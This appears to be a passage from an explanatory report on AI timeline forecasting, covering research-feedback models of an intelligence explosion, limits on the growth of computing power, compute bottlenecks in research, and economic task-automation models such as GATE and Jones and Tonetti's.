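Forethought thinks training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company can use some of its gains to train faster. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable. Davidson and Houlden add this trade-off to their simulations by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Three years of progress occur in one year in 57% of simulations with the trade-off and 56% without it.

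That result requires training runs to keep getting shorter without limit, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each brings a finite gain. Capability can then grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity by that date. Some loops can take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves.

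Ord finds it plausible that progress during an explosion would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time reached its minimum, and finally level off.

Whether research feedback is strong enough for growth to keep accelerating towards infinity matters less for forecast dates than for the mathematics, because superintelligence doesn't require infinite capability and a steady exponential can be very fast. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never compounded, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

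But a weak feedback loop can be slow if each development cycle is long. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes, and it equals r in the simple model above. An extra gain can't multiply by more than this number in each development cycle, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a three-month cycle, a small extra gain would therefore take at least 11 months to double. Burtsev also finds that the number falls below 1 as software nears the limits of a given approach, so an explosion could end and perhaps restart after a major discovery.

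### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate now, before AI does all the research, if computing power and human staff stopped growing. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much AI improves with better algorithms, and how much research effort increases with better AI. Progress would accelerate only if the product exceeded 1.

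The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research inputs double. It is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Data from Epoch AI imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research effort as the last to take the same time. To keep up that pace, a gain of 4.5 points must double what an AI company's researchers can do, which requires roughly 15% more research productivity for each point.

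The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by spring 2026, as they reported, productivity rose by about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by less than 50%, short of the 100% needed. The reported fourfold gain was probably exaggerated, which would make the loop even weaker.

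This is good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over that period. It is weaker evidence about the present, because an average doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been increasing, and they don't rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

Tadepalli objects to a different part of the standard calculation, the assumption that enough weak researchers are equal to one excellent researcher. Under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

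An intelligence explosion needs AI efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If capability improves without efficiency, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether research keeps accelerating.

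Tadepalli combines several estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and gets an r of 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

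Both values exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are too noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the lower of the two values in 80% of the simulations. Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would help more than better data on anything else in the model. The high figure for capability is somewhat doubtful because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers. Choosing a research direction may not become automatable just because AI can handle longer programming jobs.

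The central estimates of the return to research are close, at 1 for Cunningham and colleagues, 1.07 for Tadepalli and 1.2 for Davidson and Houlden. All three rely partly on the same historical studies of algorithms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They reach different conclusions mainly because they consider different stages of automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI have helped research while people still did much of the work, and find the effect only a little over half as strong as it needs to be for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Both can be right, in which case the loop would become self-sustaining only as AI took over most of the remaining research.

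Tadepalli's condition could hold before then, since it depends on how fast AI takes over tasks, not on whether it has taken over all of them. But the model makes an explosion look easier by leaving out the computing power needed for experiments. It also leaves out the possibility that superhuman research taste could drive an explosion, and this omission makes one look harder.

The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace can't settle the question either. Burtsev shows that more staff and chips can greatly speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, while a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration for some time. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will keep accelerating, because returns may change later. Measurements are still evidence, but errors in them matter most when r is close to 1, as it is in all the central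 estimates.

There is some direct evidence that returns can fall quickly. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, but their returns fell much more slowly. If AI research as a whole works like this, each new model could bring a burst of easy gains followed by a wait for the next model. However, the test was narrow, covering one heavily optimised program, and a more capable model may find improvements that these agents couldn't.

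Even a self-sustaining loop might leave AI much weaker outside AI research than within it, as people with long timelines expect. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, which are easy to test, so an r well above 1 wouldn't guarantee fast progress in work where success is hard to check.

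## Computing power: its growth and its limits

Computing power affects forecast dates in two ways. AI companies multiply their computing power every year, which makes AI more capable even if AI contributes nothing to research. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so if a company had a million AI systems doing research, most of them might be waiting for chips.

### How fast computing power is growing

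The computing power used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Companies did this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The table compares several of Epoch AI's growth rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a frontier model | 5-fold |
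| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5-fold |
| Electrical power needed to train a frontier model | 2-fold (as of 2025) |
| Length of a frontier training run | 1.4-fold |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold (since 2024) |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold (since 2023) |

The computing power used for training has been growing twice as fast as worldwide chip sales. That can continue only while the leading companies use a rising share of the world's chips or train each model for longer, and both have limits.

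So far the leading companies show little sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months.

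### When the growth has to slow

Longer training runs will probably stop helping first. A company that starts a run a few months later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length, starting later is better than training longer. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman gave a lower figure of 2.5- to 3-fold. They thought companies could keep up fivefold growth for a couple more years by devoting whole data centres to one model, but those chips would then be unavailable for experiments and customers.

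There is also a limit to how far the leading companies can grow by taking over chips that others use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

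The industry would then have to quadruple its output every year to keep them on trend. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold. AI companies and their suppliers already invest nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so at that rate their spending would exceed all of world output within about five years. Only an economy that AI had already transformed could support this. Epoch AI considers the present pace unsustainable without such a transformation, but it doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would keep adding chips.

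Financing more computing power seems manageable for now. In November 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced plans for $50 billion of American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the project. About $34.5 billion pays for chips, and Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the sale, promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent $4.5 billion of this without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Their willingness to do so is the best evidence that financing isn't yet the main limit.

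The next expansions are much bigger, though. The Information cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and argues that capital has become the main bottleneck. Anthropic's deals come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, so Huang's figure looks about right. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. At Huang's price, ten more gigawatts would cost around $500 billion, ten times what investors lent for Anthropic's project.

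Building at that scale also takes longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next would therefore wait longer each time. A company on OpenAI's path at the time would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to around 2035. OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year assumed in that forecast, but the argument could still hold because the longest delays begin when companies need new power plants and chip factories.

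Limited electricity supply and local opposition can delay individual data centres. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but demand for computing power grows faster, so data centres need more and more power from the grid. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a total of $85 billion in cancelled projects over three years, which is less than a tenth of what the industry now invests in one year. Cancellations on this scale would barely change a forecast, although a state or national ban could have a larger effect.

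Export controls mostly affect who reaches a milestone second. American rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese-made chips haven't made up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Most forecasts predict when the first company will reach a milestone, and that company is likely to be American, so tighter controls wouldn't change the forecast dates much.

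These limits can change dates by several years. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. That is 400 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 operations that Grok 4, released in 2025, took to train, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that level in early 2029, but at 2.5-fold a year it would take until around the end of 2031.

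### Why a slowdown makes forecasts lopsided

A slowdown around 2030 wouldn't affect milestones reached before then, and it would delay the most distant ones the most.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs between zero and ten more factors of ten in effective compute before it can automate AI research, with every amount in that range equally likely. Effective compute grows tenfold a year until the start of 2030. After that, each factor of ten takes three years, because companies add chips more slowly and can run fewer experiments to improve software. The table shows the forecaster's dates, starting from January 2027.

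| Chance that AI can automate research | Date if growth continues | Date if growth slows in 2030 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 | None |
| 50% | End of 2031 | End of 2035 | 4 years |
| 75% | Mid-2034 | Mid-2043 | 9 years |
| 90% | End of 2035 | End of 2047 | 12 years |

Each year before 2030 still has a 10% chance of being the year research is automated, compared with about 3% for each year afterwards. If 2030 came without automated research, the forecaster's median would move from the end of 2035 to mid-2040, even though that outcome would not be surprising.

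A slowdown also widens disagreements about dates. If one person thinks automation needs three more factors of ten of computing power and another thinks it needs five, their dates are two years apart under steady growth but six years apart with the slowdown. This probably explains some of the gap between intelligence-explosion and gradual-automation forecasts. People who expect AI to automate research before the slowdown can mostly ignore it, while those who expect it later have to add years of slower growth.

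*Slowdown After 2028* makes a more extreme version of this argument. The raw computing power of a frontier training system was on course to grow about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The essay predicts that funding will no longer support that pace from around 2029, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050. It assumes that spending on each system stops rising, so growth comes only from cheaper chips. A 2,000-fold increase takes six years at 3.55-fold a year, but almost 23 years at 1.4-fold a year. Flat spending seems too pessimistic while AI revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, which gives investors a reason to keep paying.

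Forecasts for the 2030s depend most on whether computing power keeps growing at its current rate. Kwa's median forecast at METR, late 2032, assumes that it will. If growth slowed in 2030, almost half of the time between now and late 2032 would fall in the slower period.

### Time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI's ability to do long tasks. They base the calculation on trends from 2019 to 2025, when METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months and the computing power that companies used for research and training also grew exponentially.

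In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves only as fast as computing power for experiments allows. Software progress therefore settles at a rate proportional to the growth of that computing power. If companies divide their chips between training and experiments in steady proportions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of their total research computing power:

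future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If computing power grows at half its old exponential rate, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of computing power. Models trained with ten times as much computing power had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained the large Llama models on the same amount of data as the small ones, which wastes some of the extra computing power.

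The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing power keeps growing quickly until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because AI takes more time to reach the horizon at higher reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

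The model assumes that more research labour can't speed up software progress. Adding human staff to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone by assumption, so it can't be evidence against one. Its forecasts apply only until AIs doing research start to make a large difference.

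That may already have happened. If the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach a working month (about 167 hours) by September 2027, well before the projected slowdown. Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR doesn't attribute to computing power used for training, is also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality unless computing power for experiments grew unusually fast. The 2033 date now looks much too late, but the calculation still matters for tasks that take years, or for forecasters who expect the recent pace to fade.

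### Why AI researchers might have to wait for chips

AI companies use far more computing power for research than for training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and training computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Automated researchers would add to the demand, because they would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

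Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company could therefore soon have plenty of AI agents to do research but too few chips for their experiments.

How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a formula in which σ stays constant. With equal weights on labour and computing power, and both measured relative to today's levels, it is:

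research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. With computing power fixed at 1 and 100 times as much labour, output is 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. Adding more labour shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero, so output never exceeds 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour times the square root of computing power, and output can grow without limit as labour increases.

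| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

These differences greatly affect the forecast dates. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast allowed 19 years of human research for the step after a Superhuman AI Researcher. If unlimited AI labour only doubled research speed, that step would take nine and a half years. It would take almost four years at five times the speed, and just under two at ten times.

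The exact ceiling matters only if σ is well below 1, because at 0.9 it is so high that a company would probably face other limits first. The AI Futures Model's range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour, between 2 and about 200 times, corresponds to a σ of 0.5 to about 0.88 in this formula. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At a σ of 0.7, it rises from 5 to about 17 if computing power has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

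Once labour is abundant, computing power for experiments limits research speed. If that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, research speed also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research could still accelerate for as long as companies kept adding chips at that rate, but its pace would depend on construction and manufacturing rather than on the number of AI researchers.

### Estimates of how well labour can replace chips

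Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices AI companies have made. They collected figures on headcount, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. Wages rose over this period while the price of computation fell sharply. If chips can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. If the two have to go together, the ratio should have changed little. The estimating equation is:

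log(research computing power ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of computing power) + a constant for each company

Using this equation, they estimated σ at 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, companies would use about six times as much computing power per employee (2^2.58). On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

The second version of their model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. A company's useful supply of computing power is then the number of such experiments it can run, which is its research computing power divided by the amount needed to train a frontier model. This version gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

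The two versions give different results because computation got cheaper while frontier-size experiments got more expensive. Today, for example, chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, but frontier training runs use five times as much computing power each year, so the cost of a frontier-size run more than triples. The first version treats companies as buying more computation as its price fell. In the second, frontier-size experiments became more expensive relative to staff, but companies didn't replace them with extra researchers.

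Both estimates are open to doubt. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of frontier models to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The second estimate has a worse data problem, because Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split of computing power between research and training, from OpenAI in 2024. They assumed that every company had always used a third as much for research as for training. The number of frontier-size experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

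The first estimate of the elasticity also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the two results as qualitatively similar, but they fall on opposite sides of 1. Below 1, the paper's model allows a lasting software explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which the paper considers fairly implausible. Even so, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's research output, which leaves room for a very fast takeoff before the ceiling is reached.

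Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest a company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power, or ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff or twice the chips. Until someone does this, forecasters have no good empirical reason to rule out either a severe bottleneck or a negligible one.

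### Ways around the shortage

Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treats the shortage of chips as one of the strongest objections to an explosion but doesn't find it convincing. One reason to doubt the objection is that a low elasticity of substitution between researchers and equipment implies that any field would eventually gain almost nothing from adding researchers alone, and no field of science has clearly reached that point. This is weak evidence against the objection, because no field has multiplied its workforce a hundredfold without also adding equipment.

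AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. If they could predict how a method would work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already do some of this, so it would speed up research only if they got better at extrapolating. More efficient software wouldn't automatically help if experiments had to keep pace with frontier models, because those models would become more powerful too.

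Some discoveries may also be useful only at large scale. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, a better algorithm raises capability only if the company has enough training computing power to use it. An automated laboratory could then invent excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before AI improved much. Historical gains in training efficiency came mostly from methods that suit very large runs, so this seriously limits what small experiments could achieve.

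Choosing better experiments is more promising, because an AI with excellent research taste would get more from the same chips. Anthropic has tested AI on decisions its researchers faced. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. That is progress, but making the better choice more often doesn't show that the AI's choices were several times as valuable.

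A company could also use its AI researchers to get more chips or better ones. Better designs are quicker, because existing factories can often make them. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. But such gains come in jumps. Chip performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation.

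Expanding production takes much longer, as Epoch AI's 2025 estimates show.

| What the company needs | Value of its computing power | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| More chips from existing production | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
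| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Some of these waits could shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two was normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and AI might plan projects better or eventually direct construction robots. But the specialised machines for a chip factory upgrade, which come mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing them and getting them to make chips reliably takes several more months.

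If AI automates research at the start of 2028 and soon runs short of chips for experiments, new designs might ease the shortage in 2029, upgraded factories in 2030, and entirely new factories in 2032 or 2033. A severe shortage could therefore stretch a takeoff from months to about five years. To predict a delay of decades, a forecaster would also have to assume that investors stopped paying for new factories or that AI did little to speed up their construction.

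## How models of gradual automation calculate a date

Across the whole economy, every task that AI can't do is a potential bottleneck, just as a shortage of chips is in one kind of company. Models of gradual automation therefore treat the economy as a long list of tasks, which AI takes over roughly in order of difficulty. The date depends on how fast AI takes over these tasks and how much the tasks left to people slow down the rest of the economy.

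### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done 1.8 times as fast. If AI does that half instantly, the speedup rises only to 2. If AI does 90% of the work, the corresponding speedups are 5.3 and 10. Making AI faster soon stops helping much, so further progress has to come from giving it more of the work. Raising its share from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum speedup, from 10 to 20.

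A forecaster therefore needs to know how much work has to stay human. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that nobody has measured this for knowledge work. The published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now, which doesn't show how much of that work has to stay human. For example, a lawyer may spend a third of the week in meetings even if the work requires fewer.

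The formula assumes that a job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, which means an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0. Economists usually allow some flexibility by using a higher σ, so that plentiful output from AI makes up for more of what people are slow to produce. If AI can do its tasks in unlimited quantities and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, the total output of labour rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ)).

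| Share of tasks that AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | More than 100,000 |

These are upper limits, because production also needs buildings, machines and land. But two forecasters who agree that AI will do 90% of tasks by 2035 could still disagree more than tenfold about how much this would increase the output of labour.

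### Weak links and economic growth

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a task model to study AI. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writes that AI can help to make both goods and ideas in models of this kind. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain that the 2019 model took the pace of automation as given and held constant the productivity of people and machines at each task. The model allowed explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks could prevent that growth.

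In task models, a long period of automation can produce steady growth, because each time a machine takes over a task, people can concentrate on the others. With a σ of 0.3, automating 2% of the remaining human tasks every year adds about 2.9% a year to output per person (2% ÷ (1 − 0.3)). Growth speeds up only if that percentage of remaining tasks rises.

Jones and Tonetti's own model calculates that fraction. New ideas improve machines, and a firm switches a task from people to machines once the machines are cheaper. The extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. They set the model's starting point using American history since 1950. To estimate how many tasks machines already did, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one. They estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in private business as a whole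 in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

They call this a "heroic measurement", and the results depend on it. ChatGPT's estimates imply that machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum gap would fall to 0.1 points.

Software makes up about 2% of American output, and they calculate that with a σ of 0.3, bottlenecks would limit the gain from unlimited free software to 0.9% of total output. Office and other cognitive labour accounts for about a third, and an unlimited supply of it would add 18%. The 18% seems too low as a long-run estimate because the calculation treats displaced workers as idle. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the same equations would give a gain of nearly 50%, even without new buildings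 or machines.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate two scenarios. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations must stop applying before then, as in the intelligence-explosion models.

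Even in the faster version, machines initially take over only about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, so halving the list takes about 17 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says he thinks growth won't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of these tasks. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He also thinks the dangers could come sooner than the benefits, since a criminal can do harm by breaking just one part of the economy, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

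*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links, but the speed at which AI removes them matters just as much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects earlier automation than Jones is willing to consider. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if people improve by 0.5% a year, growth of 30% requires AI to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, which is about five times the initial pace in their faster simulation. A forecaster could therefore accept a σ of 0.3 and still predict very fast growth by 2040, but would have to explain why automation will go so much faster than it did even in the computer industry.

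### From computing power to automation in GATE

In Epoch AI's model, GATE, the pace of automation depends on effective compute, which has been growing far faster than the productivity of ordinary machines. Investors pay for chips and research, companies use them to train more capable AI, and the AI takes over more tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for more chips. The user chooses inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production and the value of σ. The model then calculates investment, the share of tasks automated and world output for each year.

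*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, assumes that more training automates nothing new until effective compute reaches a certain level. Above that level, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. By default, full automation takes 10^36.5 operations of effective training compute, while the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. The gap is almost 11 factors of ten. The first five bring no new automation, and the next six raise the automated share of tasks from its starting level to 100%.

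The total of 10^36.5 is very uncertain, with an allowed range of 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI took it from a 2020 report by Cotra, which estimated training requirements partly by comparing them with the human brain and evolution. In the model, AI can also use up to 100,000 times as much computing power while it works, which has about the same effect as 300 times more training.

The table shows how these inputs affect the date. It is a hand calculation that starts in January 2025 and holds the growth rate of effective compute constant, whereas GATE recalculates that rate every year. Thirteenfold growth is the recent pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, and fourfold growth would be a severe slowdown.

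| Effective compute needed for full automation | Date at 13-fold growth a year | Date at 4-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | Spring 2029 | Start of 2033 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | Mid-2032 | Late 2038 |
| 10^41 | Mid-2036 | Spring 2046 |

The earliest and latest dates are seventeen years apart, although every row uses the same theory of how automation works. A "gradual" model can therefore give dates as early as many intelligence-explosion forecasts. It also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, which may be well before firms reorganise their work around AI.

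GATE's own simulations show even faster progress because, in the model, a planner with perfect foresight decides how much the world invests. The planner knows that automation could eventually take over work that now costs about $50 trillion a year, so investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025 looks worthwhile. Actual investment is still below $1 trillion a year. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says the model's results are not Epoch's own forecasts.

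GATE is more useful for estimating how much growth would follow from a given amount of automation. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI does about 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho then assumed that AI developers benefited less from their research, that investors doubted AI could automate more than 30% of tasks, and that workers could never change jobs. Under these pessimistic assumptions, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

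These results are much more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti's, partly because GATE's default σ is about 0.61. Both this value and theirs are plausible. Estimates for the whole economy tend to rest on slow changes in the past, and nobody knows how easily firms could reorganise around very cheap labour. GATE leaves out some things that would speed up growth, such as AI's contribution to science outside computing, and others that would slow it, such as shortages of training data. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, finds that even under conservative assumptions the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. But the model assumes that every task becomes automatable with enough computing power, and that AI can replace people in physical jobs without robots.

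### Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil reaches later dates from a broadly similar picture of the economy. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, meaning work that people can do from home, and a roughly 30% chance that this would happen within ten years.

In one argument, Erdil extrapolates revenue. Remote jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. He reasons that if AI did all of this work, the AI industry's revenue should be on that scale. If revenue at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, stayed on its exponential trend, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

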